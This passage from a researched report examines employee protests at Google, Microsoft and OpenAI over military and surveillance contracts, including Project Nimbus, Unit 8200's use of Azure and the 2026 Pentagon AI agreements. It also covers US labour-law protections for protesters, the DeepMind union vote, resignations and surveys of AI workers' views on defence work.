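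Google was still relying on the 2018 pledge to defend Nimbus that spring. A spokesperson told The Intercept, in a statement republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that Google would not design or deploy AI "as weapons or weapons systems, or for mass surveillance". On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledge, deleting the whole list of uses it had promised not to pursue. Besides weapons and surveillance, the list had covered technology likely to cause overall harm and anything whose purpose violates international law or human rights. Google instead promised "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence to keep its work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

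Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people and that countries were competing to lead in it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies that share democratic values should work with governments to protect people, promote growth and "support national security". None of these reasons concerned a fault in the old pledge, and Hassabis and Manyika did not say which contracts, if any, it had prevented.

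In 2024 DeepMind employees' best argument was that Google was breaking its own rules. Once Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, they had to persuade it to adopt new ones. Some DeepMind staff later turned to a union. The pledge that protesters won in 2018 had given them little protection, since executives could withdraw it with a blog post and without anyone else's consent.

### The campaign at Microsoft

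Microsoft employees launched the No Azure for Apartheid campaign on 15 May 2024. Their petition asked Microsoft to end its Azure cloud contracts with the Israeli government and to protect the speech and safety of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees and their allies.

That October, two employees organised a vigil, walkout and fundraiser at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Security staff told them to hold it on public land nearby because it was unauthorised and sponsored by an outside organisation. They held it on the campus anyway, and Microsoft dismissed both for breaking company policy and ignoring security's instructions.

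The campaign then turned to Microsoft's public events. In April 2025 one employee interrupted the company's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, at its 50th anniversary celebration, and another interrupted its chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft fired the first employee and ordered the second, who had already given notice, to leave immediately. In May it fired an engineer who had shouted during Nadella's speech at its developer conference. In July dozens of employees pledged to refuse work on Azure contracts with the Israeli military, according to a campaign statement cited in Engadget's *Israel is reportedly storing millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers*. The Israeli business daily Globes later wrote that about 15,000 current and former employees had protested, which is hard to reconcile with the dozens who pledged.

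Microsoft's management gave its first substantial answer on 15 May 2025. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it supplied the Israeli defence ministry with software, cloud computing and AI, but said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used these to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers do with its software on their own servers. Fortune noted that the statement came nearly three months after an Associated Press investigation of the same contracts. Microsoft referred to concerns from employees and the public, so the protests had helped to produce the review.

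### Unit 8200's recordings

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The system kept millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, so officers could later listen to calls from people who had not been suspects at the time. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the information had helped plan airstrikes.

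*Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) traces the arrangement to a meeting in late 2021 between Nadella and the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel. It reports that Nadella supported giving the unit a segregated area of Azure. Microsoft says that nobody told him what kind of data the unit would put there. The Decoder reported that leaked company documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland. It is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

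Nine days after the article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, saying that its standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance. Protesters then set up a camp at the Redmond headquarters, and on 26 August a group entered the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed four employees that week, citing serious breaches of its policies.

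On 25 September, Brad Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. The evidence concerned the defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The investigators had examined Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages, but not the customer's data. Microsoft therefore had grounds to suspect a breach of its terms, but had not itself confirmed what the recordings contained.

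### What Microsoft withdrew and what it still sells

Microsoft disabled some subscriptions used by one unit of the Israeli defence ministry, including certain cloud storage and AI services. It did not publish a list or name the unit, which the press identified as Unit 8200. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed that the company still provides the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI, including translation. Microsoft also continues to help defend Israeli government networks against cyberattack.

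The decision probably did little to stop the surveillance. According to Guardian reporting republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, well before Microsoft acted. The same reporting cited intelligence sources who said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. In ChannelNews' *Microsoft Cuts Israeli Defence Services Over Gaza Surveillance*, an Israeli official said that the loss of service had not damaged the military's capabilities. The speed of the move makes this believable, although officials have an obvious reason to say it.

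The longer-term effects on Microsoft's Israeli business were larger. The head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, and several managers responsible for governance left in May 2026 after an internal inquiry into the office's work with the defence ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Microsoft temporarily put its French subsidiary in charge of the office. As with Maven, some of the work went to competitors. The ministry had already moved some systems to Amazon and Google, and was expected to renew its main contracts on a smaller scale later in 2026, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties*.

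Microsoft also promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts, a review of how it handles employees who hold foreign security clearances, and a way for staff to report misuse anonymously. These steps fall well short of the campaign's demand. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups asked the company to suspend any business contributing to abuses by Israeli government bodies. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that protest organisers were still calling for a complete break in August 2026.

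### Why Microsoft acted

The timing suggests that the journalists influenced Microsoft more than the protesters did. Employees had protested for more than a year, and the review they helped to bring about found nothing wrong. After the August article, Microsoft opened a new investigation in nine days and cut off services within seven weeks. Smith took the unusual step of thanking The Guardian, and said that its sources had information Microsoft could not obtain without breaching customers' privacy. But he had a reason to credit reporters rather than protesters, since rewarding the occupation of his office could have encouraged another.

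Microsoft's existing terms also mattered because they let the company present the decision as enforcing a rule that applies to every customer, without taking a position on the war. They do not explain why it acted in September, since the same terms had applied in May, when it found no breach. But they help explain why Google and Amazon took no similar step. If the leaked Nimbus documents are accurate, those two companies gave up the right to cut off a customer for breaking their terms.

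Investors probably had little influence. More than 60 shareholders had proposed an audit of Microsoft's Israeli contracts, but they held only about $80 million in shares, according to TRT World's *Microsoft workers stage protest at headquarters over Israel military contracts*. That was around 0.002% of the company, and the vote was not due until December. Legal risk in Europe may have mattered more, because the data was stored in the Netherlands and Ireland. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) reported that the Israeli subsidiary's activities had left Microsoft open to prosecution there. But both that analysis and the Globes report date from 2026, and neither establishes what executives feared in September 2025.

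There is some evidence, though weaker, that staff protests helped end Microsoft's Unit 8200 contract. A technician who resigned from a Microsoft data centre in Italy in June 2026 credited the Redmond protest with helping to end it, according to Republic World's *Microsoft Worker Quits With Shocking Mass Email*. The camp and the office occupation began after Microsoft had opened its second investigation, so they cannot have caused it, but they may have made it harder for the company to close the investigation without acting. *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, by AFSC, a Quaker organisation that campaigns on the issue, credits employees, shareholders and rights groups as well as the press.

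Employees may have had more effect as sources than as protesters. The Guardian relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. It is unknown whether any of them belonged to the campaign. On this evidence, the article was the decisive cause of Microsoft's limited withdrawal, which the terms of service made easy to justify. Without the article, Microsoft would most likely have kept to its finding of May 2025. The protests had made the contracts a subject of debate inside the company, and they probably contributed more to the new reporting channel than to any other change.

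### What US labour law protects

The constitutional right to free speech did not protect the dismissed employees, because it restricts the government and not private employers. Their main protection was the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. Section 7 gives most private-sector employees, with or without a union, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", and Section 8(a)(1) forbids employers from punishing them for it. A protest is therefore protected only if it concerns the employees' interests as employees, which usually excludes protests about what the company sells or to whom.

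The boundary between protected and unprotected political speech by workers is not sharp. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected a union newsletter that dealt with the minimum wage and other political questions because these affected workers' lives as employees, but it said that at some point this connection becomes too remote. In 2024, the NLRB protected a Home Depot worker who had written "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, on an apron, because the message grew out of complaints about racism in that store. The board said that improving working conditions had to be one of the objectives, but not necessarily the most prominent. An appeals court later refused to enforce the decision on other grounds.

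In advice dated 10 July 2026, the NLRB's lawyers applied this test to Microsoft's two dismissals of October 2024 and concluded that they were lawful (NLRB, *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)*, 2026). They said the regional office should reject the charge unless the employee withdrew it. The organisers wanted to raise awareness of Gaza, collect money for relief and get Microsoft to cut ties with Israel. The campaign's petition included a demand about employees' safety, but the invitation to the event linked to the petition only through a toolkit. The lawyers thought this too indirect to make working conditions an objective of the protest.

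The employee also argued that contracts with Israel could damage Microsoft's reputation, then its profits, and eventually its employees' pay. The lawyers rejected this too, because almost any business decision affects profits, and accepting the argument would have brought nearly every complaint about management under the Act. They also found no sign that the stated reasons were a pretext, noting that Microsoft had not punished anyone for launching or distributing the petition.

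The advice is not a ruling by the board, and a lawyer at McCarter & English said that a board under another administration could decide differently. For these two employees, though, it has nearly the same effect as a ruling, because an employee cannot take such a claim to court alone and the claim normally ends if the board's general counsel declines to prosecute. The present general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants to overturn the Home Depot decision, which would narrow protection further, as Mondaq's *When Is A Protest In The Workplace Not A “Workplace” Protest?* explains. Carey previously represented Microsoft, and the docket of a separate retaliation charge, NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation* (2025), lists her among the company's lawyers. Nothing in the July email indicates that she took part in the advice.

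Protesters can improve their position by making a real demand about their own jobs, such as protection from discrimination or a right to decline military assignments, though the board has not settled how far the second would count. Their methods also matter. The Supreme Court held in 1939 that strikers who occupied a factory had lost the Act's protection. Employees who refuse only some of their duties while drawing full pay usually lose it too, a risk Microsoft staff took when they pledged to refuse Israeli military work. In September 2026 the board also dropped tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

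The National Labor Relations Act does not cover some employees, including DeepMind's London staff, who depend on British law. In February 2026 the National Labor Relations Board dropped its case over eight SpaceX engineers who had lost their jobs after an open letter criticising Elon Musk, because another agency had decided that SpaceX falls under the law for railways and airlines. That law has no equivalent protection for collective protest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor board gives up oversight of SpaceX in victory for Musk* (2026).

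The former Google employees have a better argument about the purpose of their protest than the two at Microsoft, because their campaign's demands at the sit-ins included the treatment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues. But their method means that those who spent ten hours in an executive's office will find it harder to claim protection than anyone Google dismissed merely for being nearby.

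## Case histories, 2026: protests over Pentagon use of advanced AI models

Employees who opposed Maven and Nimbus found out about those contracts after their employers had signed them. But in February 2026, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was already public while Google was still negotiating terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced its agreement only on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Staff at Google and OpenAI therefore tried to influence the terms in advance. OpenAI tightened its wording on surveillance within days, under pressure from staff and others. Google's staff may have delayed an agreement by some weeks, but Google then accepted weaker limits than OpenAI had.

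### The joint letter

By 27 February, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They called on the leaders of both companies to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. These were Anthropic's two red lines, and the signatories did not object to other defence work.

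The protesting staff argued that AI companies would have more bargaining power if they refused the Pentagon's terms together. They wrote that the government was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". A company that refused alone would lose the contract to a rival, and the military would still get a model it could use as it liked. If every leading developer refused, the Pentagon would have to accept limits or use a worse model. The plan depended on every capable supplier joining, but Elon Musk's xAI was willing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

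The letter gathered signatures quickly. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* gave an early count of 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI, consistent with the total of more than 200 in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) on 27 February. A day or so later, WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* gave 573 and 93. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put it at almost a thousand. About six in every seven signatures came from Google, but a larger share of OpenAI's staff had signed because the company is much smaller.

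The common front failed almost at once, because OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier that week that the company, like Anthropic, would not let its models be used in autonomous weapons. Hvylya's *Nearly 100 OpenAI employees back Anthropic's red lines* reported, citing The Atlantic, that he was already negotiating with the Pentagon at the time. OpenAI's signatories were therefore asking him to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon when he was close to signing with it.

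### The petition to Jeff Dean and the court brief

A separate group at Google focused on one executive, Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, had begun campaigning in January, when federal immigration agents killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to their agencies. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that he thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers left, but that Dean might be able to stop a contract by threatening to leave, because AI teams depend on a few people who are hard to replace. Dean had also signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

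In late February Turner and some friends petitioned Dean to have Google adopt the same two red lines for Gemini. The press reported more than 100 signatures, but Turner, who as the organiser was in a better position to know, counted about 250 within a day or two. He later regretted that the petition had asked for protection from surveillance only for Americans, because that made a concession before any negotiation had started.

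Dean had already criticised mass surveillance in social media posts, and on 9 March he and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic, hours after it sued. The signatories argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*). Turner sent Google's lawyers several memos urging the company to file its own brief. Google did not file one, although Microsoft did.

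Anthropic later won one of its two cases and lost the other. The brief had a clearer effect on the Pentagon's view of Google. On 18 March The New York Times, in a passage quoted by Turner, reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018. A former official said the employees' brief had increased these concerns, and that some in the administration feared Google might "bow out again". Turner, who recruited Dean and seven of the other 17 DeepMind signatories, concludes that he probably made the Pentagon more hesitant. That is plausible, but it rests on one anonymous former official, and the Pentagon would have worried about Google anyway because of Maven. The delay also did little for protesters unless Google's executives used it to ask for better terms.

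### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced its amendments on Monday 2 March, three days after the original agreement. The table compares the terms it has made public.

| Subject | Terms announced on 28 February | Terms after 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | No published change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
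| Intelligence agencies | No published exclusion | The department says agencies such as the NSA will not use the service without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or policy requires human control | No published change |

The most useful change concerned purchased data. The first version restricted only the monitoring of "private information", so the Pentagon would still have been free to analyse records bought from brokers, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out. The new wording goes beyond existing law by explicitly covering commercially acquired information.

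The new clauses still have gaps. They prohibit "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so the department could argue that they do not cover Americans' records that turn up while an analyst is looking for someone else. The main prohibition also begins "consistent with applicable laws". A government lawyer could read this as forbidding only what is already illegal, although the reference to purchased data suggests a broader meaning. Neither published clause includes the promise about the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled messages that week had raised more questions about how far it would go to satisfy the government.

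The signatories of the joint letter won no new concessions on weapons. OpenAI said that supplying its models only through the cloud was a safeguard, but a model running in the cloud can still help choose targets for people or other systems to attack.

In a message to employees that he later posted publicly, Altman said OpenAI should not have rushed to announce the deal on the Friday and that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios reported that Altman had approached Emil Michael at the Pentagon to rework the contract, and that the new language had not yet been formally signed.

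The pressures on Altman are hard to separate. Employees publicly questioned the deal, and he addressed them before he addressed the public. Some users cancelled their accounts and moved to Claude. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* credits both groups. Critics and journalists were also examining the published contract, and Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions on X. He later explained the reference to purchased data by citing "so much focus" on Americans' civil liberties. This suggests that public criticism of the text determined what OpenAI changed, while staff and customers made it more urgent to change something. A letter from fewer than 100 employees would probably not have been enough without pressure from customers and critics.

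The concession also required little of the Pentagon, which had said all along that it did not intend to spy on Americans. One official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Protesters were less likely to win a change that would have affected the department's operations.

Records released later show that staff could learn little from the published extracts. In September, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described documents that The Intercept had obtained through a lawsuit. One, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a military user's request. Another, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted the expanded version that day, three weeks before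 the joint letter.

OpenAI and the Pentagon deny agreeing to the clause. OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the language, and that the department removed it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. The dispute matters to employees because OpenAI had defended the February deal partly by saying it would not remove important technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

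### Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

On 7 March Caitlin Kalinowski announced that she had resigned from OpenAI over the agreement. She had led its hardware and robotics operations teams since November 2024, after working on virtual- and augmented-reality headsets at Meta. She was not on a safety team, and her work had no known connection to the contract.

Kalinowski accepted that AI has an important role in national security, but she objected that surveillance without a judge's oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She said her decision was about "principle, not people" and expressed respect for Altman (Oreskovic, 2026, *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal*). Her complaint was largely that the company had decided too quickly, and Altman had conceded much the same point to his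 staff five days earlier.

She made no public demand, and OpenAI had announced its amendments before she left, so her departure cannot have caused them. But it kept the dispute in the news for another week and made it harder for OpenAI to claim that the amendments had satisfied its staff.

### Google signs

Google had more to lose than in 2018. It had since won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth $9 billion and made Gemini available to 3 million department personnel, according to The Next Web. By February, the press had reported that Google had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work and was close to doing the same for classified work. Turner says that senior managers spent March assuring him the company would never sign such a deal. He circulated a memo explaining why he thought it would, citing its government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases. The Pentagon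 had also set a deadline in January, giving AI contractors 180 days, until 8 July, to accept terms allowing any lawful use.

Turner also gave Google a 25-page proposal, written on his vacation days, with alternative contract language that would rule out autonomous targeting without human control but allow uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, including two members from the cloud business, would advise on contracts and could delay a deal by up to ten days. Executives could overrule it, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would record any overrides. Turner designed the reporting rule so that executives could not drop the new limits as quietly as they had dropped the 2018 weapons pledge.

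Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that he lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who referred it to two senior policy staff. Turner says they never gave him an assessment. Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* reported that a Google spokesperson later told Business Insider the company had been receptive to his ideas. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, and he wanted Google to walk away when it did.

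On Monday 27 April more than 600 Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, asking him to refuse the deal. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that the signatories came from DeepMind, the cloud business and other divisions, and included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. They demanded much more than the February signatories had, asking Google to "reject any classified workloads". IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal* quoted their argument that nothing else could guarantee that Google would avoid the harms they feared. On a classified network, employees could not find out what the models were doing. The signatories were concerned about autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and other "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses, as Quartz's *600 Google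 employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026) reported. Turner signed although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong place to draw the line.

Google signed the agreement the same day. Employees learned of it from news stories colleagues shared in group chats, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. The nearest thing to an announcement was a note in a regular internal newsletter, in which Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, supported an emerging "consensus" on lawful use without mentioning a contract. In a later memo, Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. The employees got none of what they asked for, and the timing makes it unlikely that their letter affected the decision.

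### Whether Google can stop a use

Google's contract allows the Pentagon to use its models for "any lawful governmental purpose". As Transformer quotes it, the contract says that autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance are not intended uses, and that the models "should not" be used for either without "appropriate human oversight and control". The contract also "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

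Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, argued that "should not", unlike "shall not", creates no enforceable obligation. He also read the contract as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that prevents the government from doing something lawful. If he is right, Google has given up the protection that OpenAI says it mainly relies on. Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract appeared to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of mass surveillance, and that Google's contract lacked this guarantee. But he warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and that other clauses could undermine the guarantee.

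The qualification about human oversight weakens the sentence further. It allows an autonomous weapon if the oversight is "appropriate", a word the contract as quoted does not define. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said it is "almost impossible" for a person to review targets meaningfully when AI selects hundreds of them in a short time. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, which relays her remarks from the BBC, adds that the reporting does not establish that Google's models select targets independently.

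Google says its military agreements restrict mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics say it cannot enforce those restrictions. On the quoted wording, both are right, because the restrictions exist but the Pentagon has not clearly promised to obey them. The veto clause refers only to lawful decisions, so Google might in theory object to an unlawful one, but it would have to know about the use, and the government would normally judge whether it was lawful.

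It is uncertain how much Google can see of the Pentagon's use of its models. Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would have only "API access", which usually means sending requests to servers that the developer runs and can monitor. Turner thinks it more likely that Google installs servers inside a secure military data centre, with no connection to Google's own systems. He presents this as a guess, but classified networks normally have to be isolated from commercial ones. The full agreement could settle some of this. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept sued for the companies' contracts and received more than 400 pages, but as of September was still waiting for Google's classified contract.

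### Why Google's staff had less influence

About one Google employee in 20 signed the Maven petition, compared with about one in 325 of the company's nearly 195,000 employees who signed the April 2026 letter. A week later, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had around a thousand signatures, or about one employee in 200. The researcher added that some colleagues did not know about the letter, or even the contract, because managers had said so little.

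Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, blamed layoffs and Google's internal controls. She said that after Maven the company had shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that employees had used to organise. Dismissals over Nimbus had also shown that protesters could lose their jobs.

Other companies' decisions also mattered. In 2018 Google could leave Maven without any threat from the government. By 2026 it had seen the Pentagon try to exclude Anthropic from defence work for refusing the same terms, which OpenAI and xAI accepted. A refusal by Google would have carried a serious legal and commercial risk and might not have denied the military anything. The employees' strongest counterargument, which no company tested, was that Google was too large for the government to treat as it had treated Anthropic, and that a second refusal would have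 made further refusals easier.

The protesters also got little help from outside, whereas more than 700 academics had backed Google's employees by June 2018. In February 2026 Turner went to a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit founded in 2024, and asked leading researchers for a public statement. By his account, the association's leaders promised to poll members about a statement but dropped the poll, and the association never issued one.

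Turner reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, and he takes this as evidence that its ethics review can still block some military work. Unlike a drone contract, a contract for a general-purpose model on a classified network has no obvious military purpose for reviewers to assess, and Google may never learn what the model did.

### The union vote at DeepMind

DeepMind's British staff voted in early May 2026 to unionise over military contracts, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Their union, the Communication Workers Union, mainly represents postal and telecommunications workers. John Chadfield, its national officer for technology workers, said that acting collectively put the staff in a strong position to make demands of their employer.

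Fortune (2026) reported that the demands included an independent ethics oversight body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. The union also described in-person protests and "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. A research strike could do more damage than a petition, because Google relies on continually improving those products to keep up with its rivals.

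The vote did not by itself oblige Google to negotiate. If a British employer refuses to recognise a union voluntarily, the union can apply to a public body for compulsory recognition. But compulsory recognition covers bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could still decline to discuss its work with the Pentagon.

The right to refuse is the demand closest to an ordinary term of employment, and many technology companies already let objectors avoid military projects. It would protect a DeepMind researcher less than it would have protected an engineer assigned to Maven. Someone who improves Gemini for scientists or programmers also improves the model that the Pentagon uses, and has no separate military project to decline. The researcher who spoke to Nolan complained that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now be used to harm people without enough oversight. An oversight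 body with power over contracts would help such employees more than a personal exemption, but Google would find it harder to concede.

### The resignations at Google

Turner left in June without another job and published his essay in July. He wrote that he would probably have stayed a few months longer if Google had not signed. On his last day he told colleagues that Hassabis could not truthfully say the company's AI principles were unchanged, because Hassabis had co-written the announcement that removed the ban on weapons. Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security. Mayrhofer said management had "lost its moral compass".

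Dean, whom Turner had considered the one person able to stop the deal, had also left by 5 August, although Pichai had tried to keep him. No public information connects his departure with the Pentagon, and by then the contract was more than three months old. His departure therefore does not test Turner's theory that Google would have changed its decision if someone so senior had threatened to resign. Turner infers from the weak terms that Dean never made such a threat, but the two men's lunch was private and Dean may have raised objections that colleagues never saw.

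Two more DeepMind employees resigned in October and gave interviews to the BBC. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, had criticised the contract on social media the day after Google signed it, writing that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there. When he left in early October, he said Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for safe use in classified settings and that current models were "not robust enough" for such work, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. He also said Google seemed to have no right to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI and little ability to see how it was deployed. Kirsch's objections are mostly about reliability and supervision, which better testing and stronger contract terms could in principle address.

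Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids. She began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus. In April she complained to Bloomberg that managers answered employees' concerns by telling them to trust the leadership. The day after the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in the third week of October, saying she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

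In her letter, Liguori urged colleagues to "stay human" in the face of military work. She wrote that AI might help to decarbonise power grids and protect ecosystems in a "fantasy world", but she no longer expected it to do society more good than harm. She called the race to deploy AI agents in present conditions "a terrible idea". No contract clause would have met this objection, because it applies to the kind of general-purpose AI that DeepMind aims to build.

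Google told the BBC that it works with public bodies around the world, reviews every such contract through a consistent process, and checks that it complies with its usage policies and AI principles. The company also said that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns and that strict policies protect them from retaliation. It announced no change to the agreement. Liguori disputed the claim about retaliation, telling the BBC that people feared for their careers and felt watched.

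She gave the interview despite restrictions in her employment contract. Turner was able to publish a long account, but he left parts out, including the details of his lunch with Dean and most of the petition, which he had promised signatories not to share. During the campaign he had also avoided talking to journalists, even off the record, because he hoped to change the company from inside. Since April, at least four people have publicly linked their departure from Google to its military contracts. Others may have left for the same reason without saying so, because they were bound by a confidentiality clause or needed a good reference.

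## Surveys of AI staff and comparisons across protests

Petitions and resignations show only the views of staff who object to military work, while surveys also reach colleagues who approve of it or do not mind. The main surveys date from 2019 to 2022, before armed forces began buying language models on a large scale. They found that AI staff disagreed about defence work in general but mostly opposed autonomous weapons. Researchers who compare protests have proposed several reasons why some succeed, but none explains every case.

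### What the surveys found

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed people with AI skills at American companies between March and May 2020. The title of its report, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), comes from two respondents' reasons for and against working with the Pentagon. CSET emailed about 4,000 people it had found through LinkedIn and received 160 responses, or 4%. A later CSET summary gives 164 responses and a rate of 1.4%, without explaining the difference.

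Of the 140 survey respondents who said how they generally felt about working on an AI project with Defense Department funding, 38% were positive, about 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. When asked for the best reason to do such work, about 65% mentioned doing good, most often for their country. The most common reason against it, which 59% gave, was fear of causing harm. People who had already worked on military projects were more positive, perhaps because those who object avoid such jobs.

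Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each respondent read about one of five invented contracts and imagined that their employer was considering a bid. Of those who read about a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it. Only 42%, or eight people out of 19, were willing to work on augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in battle, a product much like the one Microsoft's staff had protested against a year earlier. The difference between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant, but the exact percentages are unreliable because the groups were so small.

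The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the US government, ran a larger survey between December 2020 and April 2021. It received 1,178 responses, a response rate of 1.1%, from engineers at Silicon Valley companies and defence contractors and from graduates of leading computer science departments. Most were comfortable with many military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, according to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reported that at least a third of respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses.

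Academic researchers were more hostile to weapons work. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. About 80% of respondents worked in academia, and some of these also worked in industry.

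The survey asked respondents whether they supported or opposed researchers in their own country developing particular technologies for its military or intelligence agencies. Most (58%) strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, which the survey defined as able to target and fire on their own once a person has activated them. Only 20% strongly opposed surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed software for military logistics. Of the respondents, 59% supported Google's decision to leave Project Maven and 9% opposed it.

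For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had "ever had ethical concerns" about a system they had been asked to work on. Between May and August 2022, 115 people responded to appeals on social media, on programming forums and at a developers' meetup, and 21 of them also gave interviews. The main question did not mention the military, but military use was the most common worry, raised by 17 people, followed by privacy with 14. Because the respondents volunteered, the survey can show what worries engineers but not how common those worries are.

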